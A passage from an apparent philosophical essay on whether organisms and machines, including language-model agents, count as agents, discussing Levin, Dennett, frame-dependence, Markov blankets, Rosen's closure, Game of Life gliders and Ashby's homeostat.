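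Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different rules. No cell could detect which rules another followed, yet cells of the same type tended to gather during sorting. In a mixture of Bubble and Selection cells, the share of cells next to one of their own type peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where the two types differed only in name. Zhang and colleagues describe the cells as acting as if they had an affinity for each other, but also give a simpler explanation. Selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as Bubble sort, so its cells reach their places early and end up together. Further runs with repeated numbers fitted this explanation.

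The scale-free account may admit too much if it includes a sorted list. A defender can say that the list belongs at the very bottom of a scale and that calling it slightly agent-like does no harm, but a scale with a place for everything needs measurements that could show when something has been placed too high. The sorting study meets only the weaker half of James's test, reaching an end despite damage. Its cells never check whether a move has worked, which also fits poorly with Levin's 2019 definition of goal-directedness as a property of feedback systems. They do compare themselves with their neighbours again after each move, but comparing two numbers gives no feedback about the order of the whole list.

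### Chemistry, definitions and ancestry

Critics of basal cognition often say that chemistry already explains the behaviour, but this alone does not rule out goals, because chemistry also underlies everything that neurons do. Levin judges talk of goals by whether it helps researchers predict and control new cases better than other descriptions do. The flatworm experiment does reasonably well by this standard, because the idea of a stored target gave researchers a reason to cut open worms that looked normal. The objection is stronger against experiments such as Adamatzky's maze, where a scent gradient completely explains the result and adding a goal predicts nothing further.

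Another complaint is that researchers have stretched the word "cognition" too far. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, worries that if memory includes everything from changes in synapses to gene regulation, it becomes unclear how cognition differs from the rest of life. Nejad Kourki prefers the term "coordination", in which parts such as cells adjust to each other through signals that support the whole, and suggests keeping "cognition" for fairly fast and reversible kinds of coordination. Regrowing a leg would then count as development rather than cognition. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims reply that cognitive scientists don't agree on a definition of cognition either, and that biologists studied the evolution of development successfully without having settled what "development" means. They also ask how much more closely a slime mould's habituation would have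 to resemble a rat's to count as cognition.

The reply is a fair defence of doing the research. But the dispute matters less for minimal agency than it seems to, because a minimal agent need not have cognition. Whether tissue that rebuilds a leg is pursuing an end depends on what it does after a disturbance, whatever the process is called.

The evolutionary evidence is the programme's weakest part. Levin assumes that every capacity grew out of a simpler one, so that human goals have a continuous history going back to cells. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, who are sympathetic, point out that similar abilities in two organisms may have evolved separately. In the double journal issue that presented basal cognition in 2021, they found only one article with a section on this possibility, and that section was about animal nervous systems. They also warn against treating simple organisms alive today as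 stand-ins for ancestors. For example, choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, appear to have lost genes that their ancestors shared with animals.

Bacteria in biofilms and neurons in brains both signal through potassium channels, but even this well-documented common mechanism doesn't explain why their memories differ so much. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims add that separate origins would not make an ability any less real, just as botanists still speak of leaves although leaves probably evolved several times. So the limited evidence about ancestry weakens Levin's history of how minds grew, but not the finding that a slime mould reroutes itself through a changed maze.

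### Distant goals without smaller ones inside

If ancestry doesn't matter, we can apply the test to machines too. Suppose a company asks a language-model agent to keep its website available for a year, and the scaffold runs the agent every hour. When the site stops responding one night, the agent reads the error log and restarts the server. That doesn't help, so it moves the site to a second server. The agent pursues the same end by different means, and it is a much better example of this than the sorted list.

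The agent's goal is also large, covering servers on several continents and lasting longer than most cells live. On Levin's account, though, the wording of a request doesn't determine the size of a self. A language model can write a plan for the year 2100 as easily as one for tomorrow, but the boundary of the self includes only what the system can also measure and try to affect. For the website, that boundary depends on the agent's monitoring tools, its permissions and its hourly schedule, since it detects nothing between runs.

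The self that pursues this goal would include both the model and the scaffold, just as the asymmetry in the coding example belonged to the two together. It would also include the file in which the agent records earlier failures. If an employee had to look at the site each morning and report to the agent, the employee would do part of the measuring, and the boundary would have to include them or shrink.

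A language model differs most from an animal in its parts. A salamander's leg consists of cells that regulate their own chemistry and descend from cells that lived independently. The parts of a language model have no comparable goals. An induction head, for example, does nothing to keep itself working. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they switched off one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. This is a kind of robustness, but the later layer preserves the model's output rather than a state of its own.

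Other parts of the technology do regulate themselves. A server's fan controller keeps the processors below a certain temperature, much as a cell regulates its acidity. But unlike the leg's length in Levin's account, the website goal isn't built out of many such small goals. Developers can also divide the task among several agents, with one watching for failures and another repairing them. The system then has parts with goals, but only because the developers or a supervising agent assigned those goals.

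Levin uses nested goals to explain how evolution produced large selves, but his definition of a self doesn't require them, so lacking them doesn't rule out language-model agents as selves. Without nested goals, though, these agents may be fragile in ways that bodies aren't, since a damaged processor doesn't adapt to keep doing its job.

Levin leaves much room for artificial agents. In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* (2024), he criticizes the wish for a sharp line between living things and "mere machines", and asks why natural evolution should have a monopoly on producing systems with goals and preferences. Bownds (2024) quotes that question in *The Fear of Diverse Intelligences Like AI* and recommends the essay, but adds that language models are not intelligent in the essay's broader sense. In *Artificial Intelligences* (2025), Levin complains that debates about AI ignore developmental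 biology and the range of possible beings. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he calls models such as GPT and Claude "just the beginning".

These statements are more about future beings than about whether a current language model has goals. Levin also has a more radical view, discussed in an interview with Thought Economics, that cognition came before life and that life scaled it up. If he is right, the lack of a metabolism can't by itself disqualify a machine. But the size of a goal doesn't determine whose goal it is. The agent that keeps the website running would work just as persistently to take it down if the company changed one line of its instructions.

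## Whether agency is a property of a system or a way of describing it

If changing one line of instructions can make the website agent work against the website, perhaps the agent never had a goal, and people just find it convenient to describe it as if it did. A sceptic can raise the same doubt about a bacterium, since a chemist could in principle explain every run and tumble without mentioning goals. If agency is only a way of describing both, it is hard to see why the bacterium should be the standard for machines.

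### Predicting a system by its aims

Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known version of the view that agency is a way of describing a system. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, summarize the three stances he distinguished. One can predict what a thing will do from microphysical facts (the physical stance), from its function (the design stance), or by attributing beliefs and desires to it and expecting it to act sensibly given them (the intentional stance). On Dennett's view, a description in terms of beliefs and desires normally needs no justification beyond its success in predicting and explaining.

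Suppose you want to predict what a coding agent will do after a date-handling test fails. From the physical stance, you would have to track the voltages in a data centre's processors. The design stance works for the scaffold, because its developers wrote the loop it runs. But you can't use it to predict which file the model will request, because the model's weights came from training rather than from a programmer. From the intentional stance, you assume that the agent wants the test to pass and believes the fault is in the date function. You then expect it to open the file containing that function, and you will often be right. The intentional stance saves almost no effort with a thermostat, so on this view a language-model agent is a better example of an agent, whether or not it maintains itself.

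These predictions can fail. A model may assert something in one conversation and deny it in another where the user's wording favours the opposite answer. Anyone who had attributed a lasting belief to the model would wrongly predict its answer in the second. The stance works better for an agent with a particular prompt and task than for the model's weights in general.

How much the intentional stance helps also depends on who is predicting. An engineer who could trace the copying circuit might predict that the agent will copy the wrong file name when everyone else expects it to act sensibly. If such methods became good enough to replace talk of beliefs, the agent would seem to stop being one, although nothing about it had changed. A defender can reply that the intentional predictions would still be accurate and much quicker to make. That is true, but agency would then depend partly on how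 much effort the other methods take. The stance also takes no account of a system's history. The network that learned to copy DQN's moves plays as DQN does, so the same attributions predict the behavior of both, but Butlin counts only DQN as an agent.

### Four choices behind a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the more general claim that agency depends on a reference frame. They divide the 2009 conditions into four properties and argue that judging whether a system has any one of them requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. The four choices together form the reference frame.

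| Property | What one has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the system ends | A stick can count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to include | A thermostat is an agent in *Discovering Agents* only if the variables include its design |
| Normativity | Which goals count as meaningful | Without some rule, a rock has the goal of rolling downhill |
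| Adaptivity | Which changes in output count | A fixed policy varies its moves with the situation but always responds to the same situation in the same way |

The argument about normativity relies on a result from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function that is 0 everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to infer goals from behaviour.

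On individuality, Abel and colleagues claim only that important quantities, such as a program's best policy, can change with the boundary. But moving the boundary can also change the verdict on agency. The Q-learner that chose between a coin and a key illustrates this if a system counts as adaptive when experience changes its response to the same input, setting aside its random moves.

1. Draw the boundary around the whole program, including its estimates and the rule for correcting them. The input is the opening position of the game. After the first game, the estimates are 0 for the coin and −0.5 for the key, so the program would take the coin. Once it has tried the key again, the key's estimate is 1.5, so it would now buy the key. The same input produces a different response, and the system is adaptive.
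2. Draw the boundary around only the rule that picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimates now belong to the environment, and the input is a pair of numbers. Given 0 and −0.5, the rule always picks the coin, and given 0 and 1.5, it always picks the key. Experience never changes these responses, so the system is not adaptive.

If agency requires adaptivity, only the first system can be an agent, although the code is the same in both cases. Engineers face a similar choice with a neural network, where the boundary could include every layer or only the last few.

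Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from agency being relative to a frame. A car's speed is relative to a frame too, yet a speed camera can measure it relative to the road, and there are good reasons to use the road rather than the sun when enforcing a speed limit. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose between frames, and mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle. They leave a formal proof of their claim to later work.

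Another difficulty is that Abel and colleagues treat every system as something that turns inputs into outputs, while the 2009 conditions also concern what happens inside. A bacterium's swimming may be consistent with many goals, but biologists don't have to infer from its swimming that the cell falls apart without food. They can also define the system's boundary to exclude the membrane, but a cell without its membrane will disperse wherever they put the boundary. Abel and colleagues expect any definition of agency to need a frame, and they may be right, since even closure of constraints depends on a chosen timescale. Still, a cell's own organization supports some frames over others, whereas nothing the Q-learner does keeps its estimates and its rule for choosing actions together. Accepting that agency depends on a frame therefore doesn't require treating organisms and programs alike.

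### A boundary from statistics

The free energy principle seems to offer a boundary that nobody has to choose. It comes from Friston and is the general theory behind active inference. Its boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of states that makes the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent of each other. Let μ stand for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the states between them. Then b is a Markov blanket if

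p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b).

In other words, once you know b, learning more about the outside gives you no further information about the inside. For *E. coli*, b might include the membrane, its receptors and the flagella. If the blanket is complete, the sugar concentration outside gives no further information about the active CheY inside.

The principle also says that a system tends to stay in the states one would expect of it. The surprise of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of that state for this kind of system. A state with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and a state with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. A system usually can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of s. The theory therefore uses variational free energy,

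F = −ln p(s) + D,

where D is never negative and measures how far the system's estimate of the causes is from the best possible estimate. As in active inference, the system can lower F by improving its estimate or by acting. One might then measure agency by how well a system keeps F low.

Unfortunately, a pendulum does well on the second part of this test. Suppose air molecules jostle a hanging pendulum, so that its angle θ varies around 0 with standard deviation σ. The surprise of an angle is then θ²/(2σ²) plus a constant. A push from 0 to 3σ raises the surprise by 4.5, and gravity and friction then lower it again.

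In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object that probabilistic descriptions of this kind may also fit pendulums, power grids and candles, so they can't by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries. They cite Nave (2025) and the best-known critique of Markov blankets, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), which distinguishes two uses of the term. A "Pearl blanket" is a technical tool of statistical modelling, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Pearl blankets have empirical support but can justify few philosophical conclusions, while Friston blankets can justify more but require strong theoretical assumptions. Finding a Pearl blanket around a candle flame would therefore not show that the flame is an individual.

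Buckley has nearly the opposite worry, that Markov blankets should be highly unusual in living systems. The intuition behind them comes from networks without feedback or time, but organisms and their surroundings constantly affect each other, which creates too many statistical links for Markov blankets to be common. Having a Markov blanket is therefore a poor test of agency, since a pendulum may have one and a cell may not.

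Defenders of Markov blankets have several replies. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that drawing conclusions about the world from a modelling tool is dangerous, but they see a continuum between using blankets as modelling tools and using them to describe the world. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder" and argues that anyone who learns by intervening has to represent their own boundary to work out what their actions caused. The agent that took its own choice of file as evidence about the fault did not represent its boundary in this way.

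A stricter criterion would require more than a return to expected states. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Friston has argued that agency arises in entities that predict the outcomes of their behaviour, compare the predictions with what happens and try to reduce the difference. This excludes the pendulum because it makes no predictions. But R-Max, the program that searches forward, also predicts the results of its moves and learns from what happens, so the criterion would answer the objection without treating organisms as a special case.

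### What the word adds to biology

Biologists disagree about whether they need the concept of agency. In 2022, the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued that it could explain aspects of inheritance and the origin of new traits that gene-centred approaches do not.

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reply that the concept of agency has no research programme behind it, and that complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. For example, biologists explain wound healing by the signals that control clotting, inflammation and cell growth. Adding that the organism has the goal of healing doesn't help them predict when healing will fail. They also argue that behaviour doesn't reveal goals, since animals reliably end up dead from many different starting points, yet nobody thinks death is their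 goal. They reject degrees of agency as well, which would rule out scale-free agency. They compare the idea to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could also fly, only less well, which doesn't help explain flight.

The science writer Philip Ball answers them in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*. He agrees that it would be bold to claim that mechanisms or natural selection can't explain agency. He writes that some proponents of agency have made this claim, and he defends only those who have not. Ball treats agency as something to be explained rather than as a rival to mechanistic or evolutionary explanations. It can have a mechanism and still be real, just as ice really melts even though melting consists of molecules breaking free of each other. Natural selection explains why hares flee from foxes, but not when a particular hare turns, which may depend on how tired it is, the terrain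 and how far away the fox is. The aim of a theory of agency would be to find common principles in how organisms combine such information and decide between competing goals.

The comparison with melting shows that a phenomenon can be real even if mechanisms fully explain it, but biologists have no measure of agency comparable to a melting point. Ball also wrote the Quanta Magazine essay, so it is not a neutral report, but he concedes in it that no proper theory of agency exists yet. Henry Potter, a colleague of the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, says there that the main task is to find ways to measure agency's different dimensions. Fulda proposes that a naturalistic account should place agency among causes and show that explanations need it. Ball's reply partly meets the first aim, but DiFrisco and Gawne's challenge on the second remains unanswered.

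DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is less damaging to self-maintenance theories such as Kauffman's, which define agency by how a cell keeps itself going. They set these theories aside because the theories don't use agency to explain anything else, and they doubt only that such theories need the word. Without the word "agent", the conditions in the 2009 definition would still distinguish a swimming bacterium from a gas in a container.

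### Okasha's four concepts

Some of this disagreement arises because people use "agent" to mean different things. The philosopher Samir Okasha separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the practice of treating them as if they were. A biologist may find it useful to ask what an animal is "trying" to maximize even if the animal isn't trying to do anything. Okasha also distinguishes four concepts of an agent. The table applies them to language-model agents, which he doesn't discuss.

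| Concept | What it requires | Bacterium | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The immediate cause of the behaviour is internal | Yes | Yes, if the system includes both model and scaffold |
| Intelligent (from AI) | It senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response | Yes | Yes |
| Rational (from economics) | Its choices are consistent, as if it were maximizing one quantity | Unclear | Only if its choices stay consistent across prompts |
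| Intentional (from philosophy) | Beliefs, desires and intentions cause the behaviour | No | Disputed |

Okasha's "minimal" concept is much weaker than minimal agency in the 2009 sense, since even a beating heart satisfies it. He thinks the concept from AI comes closest to what people mean when they say that organisms really are agents, because it captures flexible, goal-directed behaviour. But it also covers thermostats and the immune system, so it misses what is distinctive about whole organisms, which Okasha suggests is autonomy.

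Bourrat and Barron try to capture that element with a thought experiment. They imagine taking a thing out of its place and putting it back at random somewhere in its normal environment. If it can keep itself going and reproduce for a time, it is a candidate for having goals. A bacterium usually passes. A heart fails unless a surgeon reconnects it, though saying that it is "for" pumping blood is still a useful shorthand. Some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that encode the proteins needed to copy them, pass inside a cell but not elsewhere. The researcher therefore has to choose an environment, but the result depends on what the thing can do there. Bourrat and Barron apply the test only to biological systems. A coding agent moved to a random computer would probably fail, because it would stop as soon as it couldn't reach its model.

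### The bacterium as a standard for AI

If Dennett is right, the same test of agency applies to organisms and machines, which is whether attributing aims to a system helps predict its behavior. A coding agent may do better on this test than *E. coli*, because a short rule about rising and falling concentrations already predicts much of what the bacterium does without mentioning aims. The coding agent's lack of a metabolism would matter only if it made predictions based on aims less accurate.

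Frame-dependence has a milder effect. Anyone comparing a bacterium with Codex first has to say what counts as adapting and whether "Codex" means the model, the model with its harness, or the company's whole service. The bacterium can still be the standard for someone who wants to know which systems can fail by their own norms, but that interest has to justify the choice. Someone who wants to know which systems will carry out a long task without help has reason to choose another frame.

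DiFrisco and Gawne would reject the comparison for a different reason. They think the concept of agency applies only where psychological explanations are useful, which makes humans the standard and excludes bacteria. They also hold that researchers can attribute goals unrelated to fitness only to subjects who can report them. A language model will describe its goals if asked, but its answer may only reflect how people write about goals, so this requirement is hard to apply.

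On Ball's view, organisms remain a standard for AI agents because they are real examples of agency, and studying them could show what machines would need in order to do more than carry out instructions automatically. Doing so would depend on a theory that he admits is missing. Someone who regards agency as a way of describing things can accept that a bacterium falls apart without its own activity and that a model's weights do not, while denying that this difference determines which of the two is an agent.

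## Whether a computer program could meet the biological conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models fail the conditions for agency because of how engineers now build and run them. Other theorists hold that no computer program could meet the conditions, whatever its design. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second. For example, a model's weights last without any activity by the model, but a programmer can easily write a program whose data disappear unless the program keeps renewing them.

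### Rosen's closed loop

Enzymes wear out, so something in the cell has to make new ones. Other enzymes do this, but they wear out too. This chain of makers would go on for ever unless, as *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) puts it, the metabolic network as a whole repairs its own repair mechanisms. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who began publishing on this problem in 1958, held that organisms do repair themselves this way and called them "closed to efficient causation". An efficient cause, in Aristotle's sense, is whatever does the making, as a sculptor makes a statue. Rosen's phrase means that an organism takes in materials from outside but makes for itself the enzymes that work on them.

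*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives the idea as three equations:

- B = f(A)
- f = Φ(B)
- Φ = β(f)

Here f stands for the enzymes that turn food, A, into products, B. Φ is whatever makes f from those products, and β is whatever makes Φ. Something would then have to make β, but Rosen has B serve as β, so nothing further is needed to make it.

*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* describes a chemistry of this kind, with food molecules S, T and U. The catalyst STU joins S and T into ST, and a second catalyst, SU, adds U to ST to make new STU. STU also catalyzes the reaction that combines S and U into SU, so the system needs no third catalyst. Each catalyst helps make the other, which is close to the closure of constraints in a cell, although Rosen's systems have no membrane.

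In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen argued that no computer can fully simulate a system closed in this way. In outline, the argument runs:

1. If a computer can simulate every correct model of a system, one can describe the system completely by describing its smallest parts separately and combining the descriptions.
2. In a system of that kind, asking what makes each working part always leads eventually to something outside the system.
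3. In an organism, the question has an answer inside the system for every working part.
4. So at least one correct model of an organism is beyond any computer.

Rosen called the first kind of system a mechanism. According to *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, he also argued that software running on hardware is a machine and therefore could not be an organism.

Critics have attacked the first step in particular. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, point out that it assumes that taking a mechanism apart and building it up are inverse operations, and they conclude that the proof fails. They had already argued in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006) that some of Rosen's central notions are ill defined. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) questions the third step, because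 the existence of β doesn't follow from the rest of Rosen's theory and has to be a postulate about living things. Aloisius Louie, who defends Rosen, has replied to several of the critics. *Genealogies of organizational closure* partly agrees with Louie. It describes the attempted refutations as inconclusive and says that some replace Rosen's definitions with looser ones.

The equations themselves seem to be computable. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) expressed them in lambda calculus, a formal language in which a function can take any function as its input, including itself. As a toy example, let u be a function that returns itself whatever its input (u(x) = u). If f, Φ and B are all u, the three equations hold. A programmer can write u in one line. But u is plainly not alive, so satisfying the equations can't be enough to make something an organism. Rosen also required that the loop close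 in only one way, which this example ignores.

*Genealogies of organizational closure* objects that the lambda-calculus model counts as computable only if computations may run for ever. Written out in full, u is endless, because it is the function that returns the function that returns the function, and so on. But every call to u returns immediately. A metabolism isn't supposed to finish either, so it is odd to require a simulation of one to finish. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, relies on Rosen but explicitly allows algorithms that never halt.

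*Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* reports a simulation of Rosen's diagram. In some runs the system settled into a steady state, and in others it was active for a while and then died out. Runs with identical settings could end either way because the program chose reactions at random. The simulation may be an approximation that leaves out much of what an organism could do, as a defender of Rosen could argue, but a program wouldn't have to reproduce everything about a bacterium to be an agent.

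### Can an algorithm decide what matters?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that organisms do something no algorithm can do, which is to pick out what is relevant in a situation. Their argument has four premises:

1. An organism's surroundings contain indefinitely many features that might matter, and nobody can list them in advance.
2. An algorithm can solve a problem only once something has fixed the goal, the possible actions and the features to consider.
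3. Using another algorithm to fix these raises the same problem again, and so on without end.
4. Organisms nevertheless manage to pick out what matters, and even bacteria do it.

They conclude that picking out what matters is not an algorithmic process, and they compare this to Gödel's theorem that any consistent and sufficiently rich system of mathematics leaves some truths unprovable. The comparison is only an analogy, because Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that a bacterium can do anything a computer can't.

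The third premise is the most doubtful, as Jaeger and colleagues' own example of the bacterium shows. They describe its behaviour as an evolved habit with few alternatives, and say that only natural selection can give it new ways of anticipating events. *E. coli* doesn't have to decide which features of the water to consider, because its receptors already fix that. The rest of its behaviour depends on comparing recent and earlier concentrations, which a short program could also do. The regress therefore ends in machinery that the cell inherited, and a program can also get its starting point from an earlier process, such as training. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that people impose this starting point from outside, but that would change their objection from one about what an algorithm can do to one about whose goals the program serves.

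The argument also claims that algorithms lack certain abilities, and the evidence now counts against this claim. Jaeger listed common sense and ambiguous, ill-defined problems among the things that algorithms cannot handle. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that tests of common sense, such as the Winograd schema challenge, have become obsolete. In that challenge, a system must work out, for example, what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The coding agent in the earlier example also faced an ill-defined problem, since it had no list of the files that might explain why dates came out wrong.

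Jaeger could answer that a language model receives everything as tokens from a fixed set, so it lives in what he calls a "small world", where someone has already defined every possible problem. But a fixed set of inputs can come from a large world, as it does for *E. coli*, which has only five kinds of receptor for chemotaxis. This objection doesn't affect the premise that nothing is relevant *to* a system without goals. Jaeger and colleagues trace goals to mortality, because they think a system that cannot perish, or at least suffer damage, has no reason to act.

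### Stopping, copying and restarting

Jaeger's argument that software cannot perish depends on how computers work. The standard theoretical model of a computer, the Turing machine, has a head that reads symbols on a tape and writes new ones. The tape can hold any program, but it never builds the head. In a cell, by contrast, enzymes read the genome, which encodes those same enzymes. The enzymes must also fold into shape, which depends on conditions inside the cell that the genome doesn't specify. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similar point in defending biological naturalism, a view mainly about consciousness. He argues that a living brain doesn't clearly separate processing signals from keeping its cells alive.

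Because computers do have this division, an algorithm can be "stored, erased, and reloaded indefinitely without affecting its performance", as Jaeger writes. He contrasts this with a cell, which must keep working to persist. If an operator can restore a program exactly as it was before it failed, the failure does not seem to harm the program.

However, the ease of stopping and restarting a program can't be decisive, since bacterial spores can also stop and restart. The ability to copy a program isn't decisive either. A bacterium that divides leaves a near-copy of itself, but if one of the two starves, the other's survival doesn't save it. A developer could also run an agent with a unique memory and no backup, and deleting that memory would destroy something nobody could restore.

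But an agent without a backup would only be fragile, like a vase, and not precarious, like a bacterium, which must act to stay alive. Jaeger's argument is therefore strongest as the claim that what a program does usually has no effect on whether it continues to exist. Easy copying strengthens the argument because an operator can undo even failures that would otherwise have lasting effects.

Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 proposal for "mortal computation" would make programs hard to copy. Engineers normally make chips behave identically so that any of them can run the same weights. Hinton suggested letting cheap, low-power analogue chips differ, with each learning weights that suit its own irregularities. Those weights would be of little use on another chip and would be lost when their own chip failed. This makes a computation perishable but not self-maintaining, because the chip does nothing to repair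 itself. Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston later extended the idea towards machines that also act to preserve themselves.

Jaeger sets a more demanding requirement, that an algorithm generate its own hardware according to its own goals. He thinks this would need a new kind of computer architecture, computation without a strict division between software and hardware, and much more adaptable materials. Since he leaves open whether anyone could overcome these obstacles, his argument applies only to programs on present computers. He expects that if artificial general intelligence ever comes, it will come from a biological laboratory.

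### A glider in the Game of Life

Closure, like autopoiesis, doesn't require any particular material. López-Díaz and Gershenson represent closure with diagrams showing which processes produce which others, and these diagrams could in principle describe electronic parts as well as proteins. They also deny that intrinsic purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine. This raises the question of whether a pattern inside a computer could be closed.

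The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has studied such patterns in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It consists of a grid of squares that are on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on. A square that is off turns on if exactly three are. The following pattern is called a glider:

```
. X .
. . X
X X X
```

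At the next step, two of the glider's five squares turn off, two others turn on and three stay on. After four steps, the same shape reappears one square further down and to the right. Like a bacterium, the glider keeps its form while its parts change. It is also vulnerable, because turning off the middle square of the bottom row leaves only two squares on at the next step and none at the step after that.

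In *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015), Beer showed that one can describe gliders and similar patterns as networks of processes that produce one another and maintain their own boundary. The glider improves on the 1974 simulation of autopoiesis in that it doesn't rely on a permanent catalyst. Beer had earlier worked out which changes in the surrounding squares a glider survives, so a pattern in a computer can have something like a viability region.

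A glider is far from being an agent. It doesn't detect or avoid danger, so it lacks adaptivity and doesn't regulate its interaction with the grid. At most, it meets the individuality condition, and whether it does depends on what keeps the pattern going.

### Does the metabolism or the computer do the maintaining?

The philosopher John Searle remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use the remark to distinguish simulating a process from producing it. But a computer that simulates a game of chess also produces one, because a chess game is a pattern of moves. If self-maintenance is also just a pattern, a simulated metabolism might really maintain itself.

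Suppose a program simulates the chemistry of S, T and U, and stores the number of STU molecules in memory. At each step it subtracts some for decay and adds those the reactions produced. As long as there is food, the number stays near 100. When the food runs out, it falls to 0. In a flask, the catalyst itself would now be gone, but the computer's memory is still intact and stores 0 instead of 100.

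That memory also needs maintenance. In the usual kind, each bit is a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so a circuit has to rewrite every bit many times a second. The bits are therefore precarious, but the simulated reactions don't renew them, even when they keep the stored number high. The refresh circuit and the power supply maintain the charges that represent the number, and they do so equally well whether the simulated metabolism is flourishing or dead.

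A defender of artificial life can reply that a cell doesn't maintain the laws of physics either. For a glider, the computer plays the part of those laws, so the glider shouldn't have to maintain the computer. This reply holds within the grid, where the glider's squares do bring about its later squares, given the rules. A simulated bacterium with more elaborate chemistry might count as an agent in its simulated pond. But a computer, unlike a law of physics, can lose power or wear out. Nothing in the simulated bacterium responds to those dangers, so it would not be maintaining itself in the physical world.

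López-Díaz and Gershenson's position fits this distinction. They say that a diagram of closure can't show that a particular system physically realizes it, and that researchers need evidence about the system's materials, timing and response to interventions. Closure doesn't require a particular material, but the system must still renew the material it is made of.

The reply about the simulated pond doesn't support the claim that language-model agents meet the biological conditions. Unlike the simulated bacterium, they act on real files and websites but contain nothing comparable to even a simulated metabolism.

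These arguments don't rule out a program helping a physical system to maintain itself. If a program controlled a robot that found electricity and replaced its own worn-out chips, the program's output would affect whether the refresh circuit kept working. The candidate for agency would then be the robot, including its program, rather than the program alone, which would depend on the rest of the robot for maintenance as a bacterium's DNA depends on the rest of the cell.

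## Building self-maintenance into artificial systems

Engineers have not yet built a robot that finds its own electricity and replaces its own worn-out chips. They have built simpler machines that keep a few of their own variables within limits, and learning programs with something like hunger. More recently, researchers have made language-model agents operate on a budget. These systems may have norms of their own, or they may only follow norms their designers built into them.

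### The homeostat and a robot with inverted vision

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 from four connected electrical units. Each unit had a magnetic needle whose position controlled the current the unit sent to the others, so moving one needle disturbed all of them. If a needle strayed too far from the middle of its range, a switch changed that unit's electrical settings to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the needle still didn't come back, the switch moved to the next values. The switching stopped only when all four units had settled. Ashby could reverse a connection between two units, and the machine would go through new settings until it settled with the new wiring.

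A single number x can illustrate the principle. At each step x is multiplied by a, and a switch picks a new a whenever x goes above 10 or below −10. With a = 1.5, x grows from 2 to 3, 4.5, 6.75 and 10.1. If the switch then picks −0.5, x becomes −5.1, 2.5 and −1.3 and keeps shrinking toward zero, so the switch does not act again. The switch picks each a without any information about which values will keep x within the limits. Ashby called this kind of stability ultrastability.

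The homeostat would have come to no harm if a needle had stayed out of range. Ashby chose the limits, and the machine's continued existence didn't depend on them.

*Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots that steer towards lights. Each artificial neuron in a robot's controller had a normal range of activity. When a neuron's activity left that range, nearby connections began to change. An evolutionary program selected robots that kept finding new lights over a long period while their neurons stayed within range.

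Di Paolo then swapped the left and right halves of the robots' visual field, and they could no longer approach lights. In most cases this disturbed the neurons' activity, which triggered changes in the connections. After performing poorly for a long time, the robots approached lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

Losing the light destabilized the neurons only because the evolutionary program had favoured robots in which finding lights and having stable neurons went together. The link was imperfect, and if a robot's neurons stayed within range while it missed its lights, nothing prompted it to change. Di Paolo calls the results promising but preliminary. They are better evidence that internal stability can guide relearning than that a robot has any stake in the outcome.

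### Reward as a fall in need

The homeostat searches blindly, whereas reinforcement learning uses reward to direct the search. In a program such as DQN, the programmers choose what counts as reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead derive reward from the state of the body.

They describe the body by a list of variables, H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as temperature and blood sugar. Each variable has a set point, h*ᵢ. The homeostatic drive measures how far the variables are from their set points:

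D(H) = (Σ|h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises with distance. The reward for an event is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

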